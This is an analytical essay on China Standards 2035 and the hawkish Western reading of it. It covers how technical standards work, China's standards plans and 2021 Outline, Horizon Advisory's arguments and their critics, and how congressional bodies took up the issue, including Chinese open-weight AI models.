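# The hawkish reading of China Standards 2035: Horizon Advisory, congressional testimony and the case that China seeks dominance through technical standards

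## What is China Standards 2035, and why do technical standards matter?

China Standards 2035 is a project that the Standardization Administration of China, the state agency in charge of technical standards, began in 2018 to do the research for a national standards strategy. The Communist Party and the government issued that strategy in October 2021 under another title. In 2020 the consultancy Horizon Advisory presented the project to Western readers as part of a Chinese bid to write the rules for emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence. Many people have since used the project's name loosely to mean the strategy itself or Chinese standards policy as a whole.

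### Technical standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a common level of quality or safety. With Wi-Fi, for example, a phone from one company can connect to a router from another because both follow the same specification. Most standards are much less noticed. *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization* (Seaman, 2020), a paper for the French institute Ifri, mentions the dimensions of shipping containers, the width of railway tracks and the shape of electrical sockets.

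Experts, companies or national delegations draft and approve these specifications in standards bodies, which no common authority oversees. LeidenAsiaCentre's *China’s Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) puts the number of such bodies at more than 200 for information and communication technology alone. Four bodies come up constantly in the argument about China. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which works across most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic equipment, have national members. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private association, represents the United States at ISO, while the Standardization Administration, a government agency, represents China. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency of states, where China's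 industry ministry represents the country, according to the Dutch institute Clingendael. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G, and companies do most of its work. Clingendael treats 3GPP as the main arena for mobile standards, while the ITU lends a technology legitimacy by officially adopting it.

At ISO and the IEC, a national member usually makes the proposal, often because an industry at home wants it. The members of the relevant technical committee vote on whether to start work on it. If they agree, experts write a draft and send it out for comment. In each country, a "mirror committee" of domestic experts reads the draft and decides how the country will vote. The drafters revise, the members vote again, and a text with enough support becomes a standard. In 3GPP, companies bring technical contributions directly to the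 working groups and debate them there, so the outcome depends a good deal on which firms send engineers.

Most technical standards are voluntary. Seaman contrasts them with regulations, which state agencies issue and enforce with penalties. A standard can still become binding in practice if a legislator writes it into a regulation or a public buyer rejects bids that depart from it. China also has mandatory national standards, which work as regulations. Seaman puts their number at 3,000 and reports a plan to halve it. Trade law adds some pressure, since the World Trade Organization treats ISO and IEC standards as reference points and penalises countries that use their own standards to keep imports out.

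Patents can also make a standard expensive to follow. A standard-essential patent covers technology that anyone implementing a given standard must use, and so may have to license. A company whose patented method ends up in a mobile standard can collect fees from its competitors. China has mostly paid such fees rather than collected them. Seaman estimates that failing to offer competitive technology during the earlier contests over mobile standards cost China tens of billions of dollars in royalties. KAN's *China*, a 2021 article from the German commission on occupational safety and standardization, ranks the country second in the world among payers of licence fees.

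Standards can also create lock-in, where changing a standard costs so much that its early backers keep their advantage. Railway gauge is a clear example, since trains from western Europe still cannot run directly onto the wider tracks of the former Soviet Union. A de facto standard, which prevails because the market uses it, whether or not a standards body has approved it, can be just as hard to replace. But Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) warn in *Three Takeaways From China’s New Standards Strategy*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that a country that standardizes a young technology too soon may tie its own producers to methods that become outdated.

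### The plan for 2016-2020

China came late to international standard-setting, and its domestic system worked badly. Seaman reports that the authorities had accumulated as many as 150,000 standards under a 1989 law, seven times the European Union's level. Many were outdated or redundant, and some of the mandatory ones contradicted each other. In March 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out a reform. The government issued a five-year plan on 17 December, according to Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 1259/2015* (2015), and made it public on 30 December. It was the first national plan to deal with standardization alone, according to *National Five-Year Plan For Standardization System Released*, a notice from USITO, which represents American technology firms in Beijing.

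The reform aimed to build an "effective, advanced, practical and internationally influential" standards system by 2020. The State Council's official English summary, *China to build modern standardization system by 2020* (2015), lists more concrete goals. China would have 9,000 standards in major sectors such as farm products, energy saving and intelligent manufacturing, drafting would take less than 24 months on average, and the market would share the work with the government. The Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade, notes that both the reform and the five-year plan aimed to make China a "standards power" by 2020.

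A revised Standardization Law took effect in January 2018. It abolished mandatory local and industry standards and recognized association standards, which industry groups write themselves, much as American trade associations do.

### The research project of 2018

The Standardization Administration and its parent agency entrusted the China Standards 2035 research to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the country's highest advisory body in that field. The launch meeting took place on 1 March 2018. SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists four subjects of study:

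- the position and goals of a standardization strategy
- the Chinese standards system, its methods and its evaluation
- standards in support of "high-quality development", the official term for growth that rests less on sheer volume
- the joint development of civil and military standards

The researchers were to finish by the end of January 2020 with an overall report of suggestions for the Party's Central Committee and the State Council.

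SESEC (2019) reported that by December 2019 the team had visited more than 20 provinces, talked to 100 enterprises and drawn on more than 300 experts from research institutions. It had also discussed strategy with ISO, the IEC and the national standards bodies of Germany, the United States, Britain, France and Japan, among others. The draft outline of the team's report made one radical proposal, which was to keep only two of China's five kinds of standards (national, sectoral, local, association and enterprise), the national and association ones. The researchers also recommended that China take a larger part in drafting and revising international standards and align its strategy with those of ISO and the IEC.

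The findings went to the State Council in early 2020, but the project group did not publish its final report as a plan named China Standards 2035. In 2021, KAN noted that neither an official final report nor a government resolution based on one had appeared, although the State Council was reportedly discussing an unpublished paper as a template for the national strategy.

### The 2020 Main Points

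In March 2020 the Standardization Administration of China released its annual work plan, *2020年全国标准化工作要点* (2020), or Main Points of National Standardization Work in 2020. Much of the early Western alarm rested on this text. Under its first item, the agency was to assemble a group from the regions and industry departments to draft a "National Standardization Strategy Outline", after absorbing the research results of the China Standards 2035 project and hearing opinions from all sides. Under the second, it was to support a further study by the Academy of Engineering on the development strategy for national standardization.

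So by the spring of 2020 the agency was treating the project as source material for a document that others had yet to write. It gave the same account at a meeting with its American counterpart on 23 November 2020, where it presented a China Standardization Strategy that "stems from" the research project (ANSI 2020).

### The 2021 Outline

The Central Committee and the State Council issued the National Standardization Development Outline on 10 October 2021. The full English text in SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021) has nine chapters and 35 items, on subjects ranging from quantum information to rural toilets. It contains four main numerical targets, all for 2025. Two of them have earlier versions in the plans for 2020, and a third can be compared with an earlier official figure.

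| Measure | Earlier figure | Target for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International standards converted into Chinese ones | 79%, official rate around 2019 (Seaman) | more than 85% |
| Average time to develop a national standard | under 24 months by 2020, for standards generally (China's State Council) | under 18 months |
| Key-technology and applied science projects that yield standards research | none | more than 50% |
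| National technical standards innovation bases | up to 60 hoped for by 2020 (Seaman) | more than 50 |

Translators have disagreed about what the 50 percent measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it as the proportion of "standardization research content" in science programmes. The Chinese text on the website of China CDC, the national disease-control agency, supports the reading in the table, which is the share of projects that produce results for standards.

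The conversion rate is easy to get backwards. Sheehan and colleagues describe it as a target to align 85 percent of China's domestic standards with international ones. In both English translations, the percentage refers to international standards that China has converted into domestic ones, so it doesn't show how many purely Chinese standards exist alongside them. Sheehan and colleagues are right, however, that the number deserves little weight, because officials have so much freedom to decide what counts as alignment. Estimates of the rate differ so widely that they almost certainly measure different things. Seaman's interviewees put the effective adoption rate at roughly 50 percent when the official rate was 79 percent, because China often modifies an ISO standard slightly before issuing it. A German engineering association cited by KAN arrived at 24 percent for 2019.

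The Outline covers artificial intelligence only briefly. Item 3 calls for standardization research in artificial intelligence, quantum information and biotechnology, and then for work on standards for robots, connected vehicles and the safety of driverless vehicles. The Outline sets no numerical target for AI. The detail is in separate documents, such as CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020), a translation of guidelines that the Standardization Administration and several other state bodies issued the year before the Outline. The guidelines cover the whole field, from basic to applied technologies, and are most detailed on language and speech.

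The Outline goes further on market-led standards. It called for the supply of standards to shift by 2025 from government leadership to equal emphasis on government and the market. Under item 25, market actors are to develop a much larger share of standards, associations are to produce more of their own, and the government is to have a mechanism for adopting the good ones. Mandatory national standards still set minimum requirements for health, safety and the environment. Yet item 34 affirms the Party's overall leadership over standardization, and provinces are to include standardization in their performance evaluations. Sheehan and colleagues take the push toward industry seriously because, they argue, no government has enough engineers to write all the standards a modern economy needs. They see it as a way to strengthen the state-centred system rather than leave it.

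Under items 22 to 24, which cover international work, China is to meet its obligations as a member of international standards bodies, adopt international standards, seek mutual recognition of Chinese and foreign standards, and translate its own into other languages. It is also to cooperate on standards with the BRICS and APEC groups and with countries in the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme. The government guides this work and enterprises play the leading role. Foreign-invested companies are to take part in developing Chinese standards in accordance with the law, and China will encourage international professional standards bodies to set up in the country. The Outline sets no target for posts in standards bodies or for the number of international standards that China proposes.

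### One name for two things

The Outline differs greatly from what outsiders had learned of the project. It drops the plan to cut five kinds of standards to two and keeps all five. According to Sheehan and colleagues, the project's recommendations had met fierce resistance from other ministries and local standards bureaus, which stood to lose the power to set standards. None of the Outline's 35 items is devoted to civil-military standards, which had been one of the project's four subjects.

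Many Western texts nonetheless treat the project and the strategy as one. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission), *Beijing’s Promotion of PRC Technical Standards* (Bowen, 2020) described a "nascent action plan" that Beijing might roll out within months. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. China Briefing's *What is the China Standards 2035 Plan* said that China was about to release a plan "to write global standards for the next generation of technology". Clingendael still wrote of a "CS2035 strategy" in 2025. Part of the confusion began in Beijing. SESEC's 2018 report shows that in January of that year the Standardization Administration itself was using the name for the strategy it meant to draft.

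### After the Outline

More detailed plans followed. One, which CSET translated as *“14th Five-Year” Plan for Promoting the High-Quality Development*, covers the standards system up to 2025 and names the technologies for which China was writing national standards. ORCA, an Indian research organisation, describes action plans from 2022 and 2024, and says the 2022 plan included pilot projects in fields such as intelligent manufacturing and new materials.

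The Outline's four targets were due at the end of 2025. China's market regulator announced a conversion rate of 88.9 percent for that date, according to The Star's *China’s international standards conversion at 88.9%* (2026), so China met the conversion target by the official count. The regulator also reported that China led the drafting of 285 international standards that year, up 26.7 percent.

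The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026-2030, has no headline targets for standards to succeed these numbers. SESEC's *12 Items Related to Standards in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* counts twelve items that mention standards in the Party's proposal of October 2025. The plan itself, published on 13 March 2026, has 20 key targets, according to SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up*, covering such things as research spending, patents, carbon emissions and grain. The Outline never set figures for 2035, only the aim of an "internationally-compatible" system that the market drives and the government guides.

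## What did Horizon Advisory argue, and does its evidence support it?

Horizon Advisory, a consultancy whose customers are companies and governments, studies how China competes with other countries through industry, trade and technology. Its co-founders, Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, are also senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, according to Brookings (2021). *China's Strategic Aims in Africa* (de La Bruyère, 2020), testimony to the Commission, describes the firm's method as open-source research on what Chinese strategists write and where the country puts its resources. The founders read Chinese-language plans, speeches, newspapers and journals that few Western policymakers see.

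The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' biography of Emily de La Bruyère credits her with the first Western analysis to document the China Standards 2035 "national plan". That gives her too much credit, since SESEC had already described the research project to European readers in 2018 and 2019.

Horizon's 2020 report is hard to find publicly, but de La Bruyère has made the case again in later work. The main texts are her essay for the Hinrich Foundation, *China's quest to shape the world through standards setting* (de La Bruyère, 2021), and her chapter on standards in *China's Digital Ambitions* (de La Bruyère, Strub and Marek, 2022), a volume from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American institute.

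### The argument

The argument starts from a theory of history that de La Bruyère finds in Chinese writing. In this theory, an industrial revolution comes when a new factor of production appears, as capital once joined land and labour, and the latest such factor is data. The leading country owes its position to its command of the older factors, so a new one gives its rivals a chance to challenge it. She applies the same reasoning to standards, arguing that the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea benefited from the last revolution largely because they controlled international standards, and that China could challenge them only at the margins while the technology stayed the same. New digital technologies need new specifications, and need them more than older technologies did, because they combine parts from many makers that have to work together.

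Whoever sets the new standards gains licence income, a head start and lock-in. De La Bruyère's example is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Suppose 3GPP adopts a way of transmitting data on which Huawei holds a patent. A rival 5G equipment maker would have to pay Huawei for a licence, because without the method its equipment wouldn't work with everyone else's. Huawei's engineers already know the method and could have products ready while the rival was still redesigning its own. Once operators had built their networks around the method, they would switch to a better one only if it was worth the cost of replacing those networks. De La Bruyère adds that those who set a standard can steer what others build on top of it. She quotes Zhang Xiaogang, a former head of ISO, who suggested that 5G standards would influence the development of household robots.

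She argues that China is unusually well placed to win this contest because its size gives it considerable influence in standards bodies and central coordination lets it use that influence. In 2020, for instance, China's satellite navigation office brought together a state research institute, Huawei, ZTE, Datang and the three big Chinese mobile operators to submit four proposals to 3GPP for its Beidou navigation system. American or French companies in the same body may well be rivals. One ISO delegate told her that China's delegates act "like a group", while those from other countries act like individuals.

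China's industrial capacity can also produce de facto standards without a vote. Chinese companies that build infrastructure abroad tend to follow Chinese standards, and the contracts often require it. De La Bruyère also identified 36 multi-source agreements since 2000. These are private deals in which several manufacturers agree to make compatible products. Chinese companies took part in none before 2016 but made up about a quarter of the participants in 2020. Foreign companies that want to sell in China also have a reason to follow its national standards.

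The last advantage is China's intent, since other governments have mostly left standards to companies. De La Bruyère argues that companies have long fought over standards, citing reports that Microsoft packed delegations and bought votes in 2007 to get its Office file format through ISO. The case also shows that aggressive campaigns in standards bodies did not begin with China.

### How far the Huawei example goes

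The mechanism in the Huawei example is real, but 5G contains many patents with many owners. Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, cited a Japanese research firm's 2020 ranking in his essay for *Navigating China's Growing Digital Influence* (de La Bruyère, Kania and colleagues, 2021), a roundtable to which de La Bruyère also contributed. Huawei ranked third in the number of 5G standard-essential patents it held, behind Samsung and Qualcomm. By de La Bruyère's own logic, Huawei needs licences from them as well. Its earnings from 5G depend on both the fees it collects and the fees it owes, and its patents give it a strong bargaining position rather than control of the network. Ding also cited an estimate that China's payments for American intellectual property rose from $755 million in 1999 to $8.3 billion in 2017.

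Lock-in also has a time limit, because if a technological revolution can loosen America's hold on standards, as the first step of the argument claims, a later one can loosen China's. De La Bruyère comes close to saying so in *Made in China 2025* (de La Bruyère, 2025), her testimony to the Commission, where she writes that if China fails now it will have no second chance until the next revolution. An advantage lasting one generation of technology is worth a great deal to the companies that hold it, but it is much less than the lasting control over technology and politics that proponents of the hawkish reading fear.

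### From markets to politics, and to AI

The final step in the argument is that commercial advantage becomes political influence. In her introduction to the 2022 volume, de La Bruyère compares China's goal with Amazon's position in American retail. Amazon can see what sells and decide what shoppers see. She argues that a country that built and governed the networks that carry goods, money and information would have similar power over other countries.

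In her February 2025 testimony, de La Bruyère gives an example that concerns a mineral rather than a technical standard. China produces some 80 percent of the world's graphite, a critical material for batteries. When American graphite producers asked for duties on subsidised Chinese graphite, US battery makers opposed the duties because they wanted to keep their cheap supply. She concludes that companies that rely on China end up defending its interests.

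That may be right about graphite, but it doesn't carry over easily to standards, and the argument is weakest here. China can withhold graphite or change its price, but it can't take back a published specification, which anyone may follow if they pay the licence fees. To get the same leverage from a standard, China would also need to control the equipment, the service or the data, which depends on market share and ownership. The design of a standard can provide political influence more directly. Ding cites researchers who warned that some Chinese proposals for the internet would give network operators more control and make closer surveillance possible. Such a standard would have political effects no matter who sold the equipment.

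De La Bruyère extended the argument to artificial intelligence in her July 2025 testimony to a Senate committee, *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (de La Bruyère, 2025). She said that OpenAI changed the field, but that the Chinese company DeepSeek then matched the performance of American leaders at a fraction of the price. She argued that China could therefore supply the "algorithm layer", the foundation on which other companies build their AI products, and she expects the real rewards to come from those products. If China won the wider technology contest, she said, it would own the main information networks, the rules and standards that guide them, and the data they carry, and other countries, including the United States, would become "vassal states".

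This is a claim about a de facto standard. Developers would build on Chinese models because they are good and cheap, without needing a standards body's approval. The argument also depends on lock-in here, and de La Bruyère gives no evidence that a company which starts with a Chinese model would find it hard to leave. Replacing a mobile network means replacing hardware across a country, whereas a software company can often switch models far more easily. On formal AI standards, Ding cited a 2020 master's thesis from Peking University which found that China had only moderate representation in the relevant ISO and IEC groups, and that Western governments had exaggerated its influence. The thesis predates DeepSeek's rise by several years, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

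### What the Chinese texts prove

The line "whoever obtains the standards gains the world" recurs in this literature. It opens the 2021 Hinrich essay and appears again in the 2022 chapter. A variant ends the findings of *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (Doshi, de La Bruyère and colleagues, 2021), a Brookings report that Picarsic also co-wrote. The line comes from a 2015 article by Guo Zhanheng in *Zhejiang Daily*, a provincial newspaper, about Xi Jinping's ideas on standardization and how Zhejiang had applied them. Xi had once led the province, so the article is a little more than a local opinion column, but it is not a policy document.

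The phrase is also a stock formula. It is common in Chinese corporate and policy discussions of standards, according to the web summary of Brookings' *China as a 'cyber great power'*. In the 2022 volume, de La Bruyère cites another article headlined "Those Who Win the Platform Win the World". People who use the formula for both standards and platforms are stressing that a subject is important rather than reporting what the state has decided.

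Academic articles raise a similar problem. The clearest statement of the theory in the 2022 chapter comes from Du Chuanzhong of Nankai University, who argued in 2019 that the country that leads in standards will have the first-mover advantage in the new industrial revolution. De La Bruyère names Du and his journal in the text, but the footnote there cites a work plan from China's industry ministry. This is probably a slip, since a later footnote cites Du's article in full, but a reader who checked only the first footnote would think the ministry had made Du's argument.

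Doshi and colleagues write that anything they can't attribute to Xi is less authoritative, and that officials and academics hold a range of views. They use lesser sources because Xi rarely discusses a technology in detail and senior officials avoid sensitive subjects, such as the military uses of 5G. That is a fair reason to read Chinese academics, who may show where official thinking is heading. They also judge a source partly by how far it echoes other Chinese strategic writing, which is a less reliable test. Chinese officials and scholars routinely repeat the leadership's phrases, so an echo may show only that a phrase has spread. Even Xi's own statements can require interpretation. The report quotes him on a great-power contest over "ideas and discourse power" and explains this as a reference to internet governance and standards, though the quoted words mention neither.

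The 2022 chapter also cites some official plans, which are better evidence. In its plan for 2016-2020, the State Council said that China would take part in at least half of all drafting and revision in recognised international standards bodies, hold more of their leadership posts, and promote Chinese standards through construction contracts and equipment exports. As early as 2008, the Standardization Administration wrote in its annual work plan of Chinese companies leading entire global industries, and of seeking African countries' support in standards bodies. These plans leave little doubt that the Chinese government wants more influence over international standards and expects to benefit commercially. They are much weaker evidence of how soon it will succeed. Fourteen years after the 2008 plan, de La Bruyère herself conceded that China's influence on the international system "remains limited",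 though she expected its rapid growth to change that.

The 2020 Main Points, which de La Bruyère and Picarsic treated as a preview of the final strategy, is milder than the newspaper slogans. According to a summary published that March (SESEC, 2020), its international tasks for China were to keep taking part in international standards work, meet its responsibilities as a permanent member of ISO and the IEC, support the IEC's Chinese president, and propose "Chinese solutions" for improving the governance of standards bodies. The last task suggests that China wanted a say in how the bodies run as well as in what they publish, but none of the tasks amounts to a plan for writing the rules of emerging technology.

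De La Bruyère's account of the project became more accurate over time. The 2021 essay still called China Standards 2035 a plan that defined China's goals for international standards, while the 2022 chapter correctly describes it as a research programme. Her reading of the strategy that followed, the 2021 Outline, is more selective. She presents it as a fourteen-year project to develop standards, especially digital ones, and export them globally. Exporting Chinese standards is part of the Outline, but its only numerical target for international standards is for adopting them in China.

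### Propaganda, ministries and the hawkish reply

Naomi Wilson thinks Western officials take such plans too literally. In *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination* (Wilson, 2020), a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, she called them part inspiration, part aspiration and part "chest-puffing propaganda". She thought Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial plan, was more like a coach's pre-match speech than an order. She also argued that companies adopt standards voluntarily, that experts accept proposals by consensus, and that Chinese subsidies reward the number of proposals rather than their quality. Ding agrees with her about the subsidies and adds that some Chinese participants split one proposal into several to raise the count.

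Wilson's point about voluntary adoption goes too far, since a contract or a shared network can leave a company little choice. She also made the mistake she warned against. Like Horizon, she was describing a strategy that nobody had written yet. She said it set benchmarks such as more Chinese standards becoming international ones, but the Outline turned out to have no such target.

Both sides have interests in this debate. Horizon sells geopolitical analysis, and demand for it grows when companies and governments worry about China. The U.S. State Department helped fund both the 2022 volume and the Brookings report. Wilson was senior director of policy for Asia at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, and in her post she complains about what American tariffs on Chinese goods cost such companies.

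Sheehan and colleagues see less unity in the Chinese state than the hawkish reading requires. Other ministries resisted the project's recommendations, so the Standardization Administration's annual work plan is a poor guide to what the whole government will do. Sheehan and colleagues also point out that Chinese officials use demanding standards to force manufacturers to improve their products, a domestic purpose that de La Bruyère largely passes over. One official told the scholar Tim Rühlig that the country simply needed better quality. The shift towards industry-led standards is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the state directs every proposal, although Sheehan and colleagues stress that the Party has been tightening its control over companies at the same time.

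They also point out that in the 1990s and early 2000s, China wrote its own standards to keep foreign products out, and other countries wanted it to align with international ones. Now that China promises to align, many of those countries will suspect it of forcing its own standards on everyone else. If both choices count as proof of hostile intent, we can't use the texts to test the hawkish reading.

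The best hawkish reply on the evidence is that China speaks differently at home and abroad. Doshi and colleagues found the phrase "cyber great power" in the title of almost every major speech Xi had given to domestic audiences on telecommunications and network strategy since 2014. They found it once in six years of remarks by Foreign Ministry spokespersons. If the competitive language were bluster for foreigners, we would expect the opposite. But Wilson had said that Made in China 2025 was mainly for a Chinese audience, so the finding doesn't refute her. The comparison is also uneven, since spokespersons mostly answer journalists' questions and have little reason to mention a domestic strategy by name. The ambition wasn't much of a secret either. Doshi and colleagues report that Xi used the phrase at the World Internet Conference in 2015, and the State Council announced in English that it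 wanted an internationally influential standards system.

Sheehan and colleagues, who are not hawks, offer a stronger reply. They write that a burst of activity almost always follows when the central government issues a strategy, because officials see a chance to prove themselves and companies see a chance to win subsidies. A plan can therefore have large effects even if it is partly propaganda and the ministries disagree about it. They add that new prizes and subsidies for standards work will encourage the collusion and pressure that other participants have accused Chinese delegates of.

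The known cases give mixed evidence of such pressure. Du described a 3GPP meeting in Reno in 2016 at which almost all the Chinese companies backed a coding method led by Huawei. He attributed this to nationalism and tacit coordination, which is not the same as an order from Beijing. In a separate 5G decision, Lenovo, another large Chinese company, voted for a technology led by Qualcomm over a Huawei alternative. When the vote became widely known in 2018, Lenovo's founder faced a public backlash in China for a lack of patriotism. A Chinese company could evidently vote against Huawei, but it might be criticized for it at home. Sheehan and colleagues also mention reports that Chinese participants have been made to vote for Huawei's proposals, but they leave open how often this happens.

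## How did the argument reach Congress, and what does it ask governments to do?

The Commission had a description of China Standards 2035 before Horizon Advisory published one, though Horizon made the project better known. Ray Bowen, an analyst at Pointe Bello, described the project in written testimony dated 6 March 2020. His source for the name was a Chinese news report from January 2018, which he had consulted by July 2019. Horizon's first report on the project came out on 14 April 2020, according to a footnote in de La Bruyère's testimony that May.

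### The hearing of March 2020

The Commission planned a hearing on Chinese norms and standards for 13 March 2020, but the pandemic closed the Capitol grounds to the public. Members instead took written testimony and sent the witnesses written questions. The Commission's *A 'China Model?'* (2020) contains both, along with the transcript of an April roundtable that covered only the first panel, on China's political model. The panel on technical standards, made up of Bowen, Naomi Wilson and the Council on Foreign Relations' Adam Segal, was not part of the roundtable, so its witnesses could not question each other's claims in front of the members.

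Bowen described a campaign that the Party, the government and the armed forces ran together. He argued that Chinese companies abroad had to carry it out and that state finance let them enter markets where they could expect no early return. His best evidence is an official plan for 2018-2020 to put standards clauses into diplomatic, business and customs agreements as part of the Belt and Road.

Bowen also based a military argument on a 2017 plan in which China's science ministry and a committee of its Central Military Commission called for military and civilian standards to be compatible by 2020. He inferred that spreading such standards abroad would prepare the way for Chinese military power. The plan is good evidence of what China wanted at home, but it doesn't show that Chinese forces could use a foreign railway or network just because its builders had followed Chinese specifications. They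 would also need the host government's consent or leverage over the operator.

In a post for the Council on Foreign Relations that year, Wilson saw much less room for orders from Beijing. Nadège Rolland of the National Bureau of Asian Research, a witness on the first panel, disagreed with Bowen about how finished the Chinese design was. She thought China's leaders had not described the world order they wanted, "partly because they are not entirely certain themselves". She expected them to weaken the parts of the existing system that threatened them and carve out a sphere within it, but not to overthrow the whole system. Her account fits the later history of the standards strategy better than Bowen's, since the 2021 Outline dropped the project's most radical proposal.

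### De La Bruyère on Africa

De La Bruyère's testimony of 8 May 2020, on China's aims in Africa, centred on an official Chinese principle, "Two Markets, Two Resources". She read it as a policy of protecting China's own market and resources while gaining control over those abroad. She said China's ultimate ambition was to set global standards. Many African countries were building their railways, payment systems and industries almost from scratch, so China could introduce its specifications there cheaply. She suggested that if African governments adopted Chinese standards for financial technology, Beijing might use their support to spread its digital currency worldwide, much as it already used their votes at the United Nations.

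Most of her evidence concerns minerals, with cases on Angolan oil, Congolese cobalt and South African platinum. China's share of South Africa's platinum exports, for example, rose from 8 percent in 2010 to more than 20 percent in 2018. She offers no comparable case of an African country that adopted a Chinese standard and then backed it in a standards body.

None of her recommendations was about standards bodies either. She wanted Congress to have American interests ranked by region and field, starting with studies that agencies would finish in 60 days, and to publish the result so that private investors could use it. She called a bill already introduced in Congress for an Office of Critical Technologies and Security "an admirable starting point" for the ranking. She also proposed a small strategy office, separate from the National Security Council, that would report directly to the president.

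### From the Commission's reports into law

In its annual report of December 2020, the Commission asked Congress to consider creating an interagency committee of senior officials to coordinate American policy on international standards. Congress took a more modest step in the defence authorization act that became law on 1 January 2021, which required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to arrange a study of Chinese influence on international standards for emerging technologies. The act listed China's 2035 standards project among the subjects to assess and treated it as a strategy, nine months before China issued the 2021 Outline. The act gives no source for the name, so it is unclear from the text whether the drafters took it from Horizon, from Bowen or from the press.

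De La Bruyère testified to the Commission again in February 2025, at one of six hearings that informed its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025). The Commission took testimony from 50 expert witnesses for the report, which does not credit any of them with its standards proposals.

Those proposals are a small part of the Commission's 28 recommendations. ANSI's *U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission Releases 2025 Report to Congress* (2025) lists the recommendations that bear on standards, and only those on biotechnology and on robotics and other autonomous systems involve international standards. In biotechnology, the Commission wants Congress to fund a laboratory at NIST that would write standards for biological measurements, materials and models and get them adopted worldwide. In robotics and other autonomous systems, it wants the Commerce Department to "lead international standards development",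 investigate Chinese dumping and tighten export controls. The remaining items concern cybersecurity requirements for American infrastructure, which are closer to regulation. The Commission also wrote that China had mobilized to dominate "quantum systems and standards", but its quantum proposals are for research funding, training, laboratories and a software institute.

The biotechnology proposal is awkward for the hawkish reading because the Commission wants American standards "adopted globally as the foundation of the 21st-century bioeconomy". If a Chinese ministry had written that about Chinese standards, analysts would quote it as proof of a bid for dominance. A hawk can reasonably answer that it matters which government holds the advantage, but that answer rests on distrust of the Chinese state, since both sides have the same ambition.

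The proposal for robotics would also change how the United States sets standards, which private organisations have traditionally led. Having the Commerce Department lead the work would make the American system a little more like the Chinese one.

By 2026 the Commission had moved on to the AI industry as a whole. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has ten chapters, none devoted to standards bodies. The AI chapter is about China's bid to control the "stack", the technology from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports that the Commission made 30 recommendations, mainly on AI, chips and data security.

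*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by one of the Commission's analysts, explains part of the shift. It found that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' source code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and charge far less than their competitors. Wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Chinese technology becomes a de facto standard in this way, votes at ISO will have little effect.

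### The House Select Committee

The House Select Committee's main reports give little space to standards bodies compared with chips and investment. The three parts of its December 2023 economic strategy, *Reset, Prevent, Build*, cover the terms of trade with China, the American money and technology that help China's military, and the rebuilding of industry at home and with allies.

Two investigations from November 2026 have the same priorities. The first, on how China acquires advanced chips and AI capabilities, includes the line "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack", according to ANI's *US Congressional Committee accuses China* (2026). In it, the committee complains about smuggling and fraud.

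The second investigation is closer to the argument about standards. The House Select Committee on China carried it out with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). In a press release of 20 November, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the Select Committee accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its AI models. The two committees found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. They regard the free distribution of these models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent.

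The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment small American carriers kept buying because it was affordable and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. This lock-in argument has the same weakness as de La Bruyère's version, since models are often easier to replace than network equipment. But the committees also found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track, which helps their case because a company can't replace a model it doesn't know it is running.

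Their recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, identifying which models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing the illicit extraction of capabilities from American models, and setting lasting rules with allies. None of the headings mentions standards bodies. De La Bruyère has testified to the House Select Committee too, but Luong had written about the spread of Chinese models for the Commission months earlier. The similarity of their arguments doesn't show who persuaded whom.

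The new House majority will decide in January 2027 whether to renew the committee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* argues for keeping it with a new mandate, which would include defending against a second wave of Chinese exports and finding a workable path to cooperation.

### More Americans in the room, or fewer Chinese

The simplest remedy is to send more American experts to standards bodies and pay for their time. The Biden administration's national standards strategy of May 2023 took this approach, promising research funding, training and wider participation while leaving the private sector in the lead. The approach suits company-led bodies such as 3GPP, but public money could also reward quantity over quality, as Wilson and Ding say Chinese subsidies do.

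Greater transparency is meant to expose pressure on delegates. If standards bodies published every company's vote, outsiders could more easily spot a group that always voted together. But publishing votes could make it harder for Chinese companies to vote against one another, as the backlash against Lenovo's founder suggests.

Coordination with allies makes sense at ISO and the IEC, where national members vote. The United States and the European Union agreed in May 2022 to share information about standards proposals that might affect their common interests. They can warn each other of a proposal fairly easily, but agreeing on a rival one is harder because American and European companies compete for the same royalties and customers.

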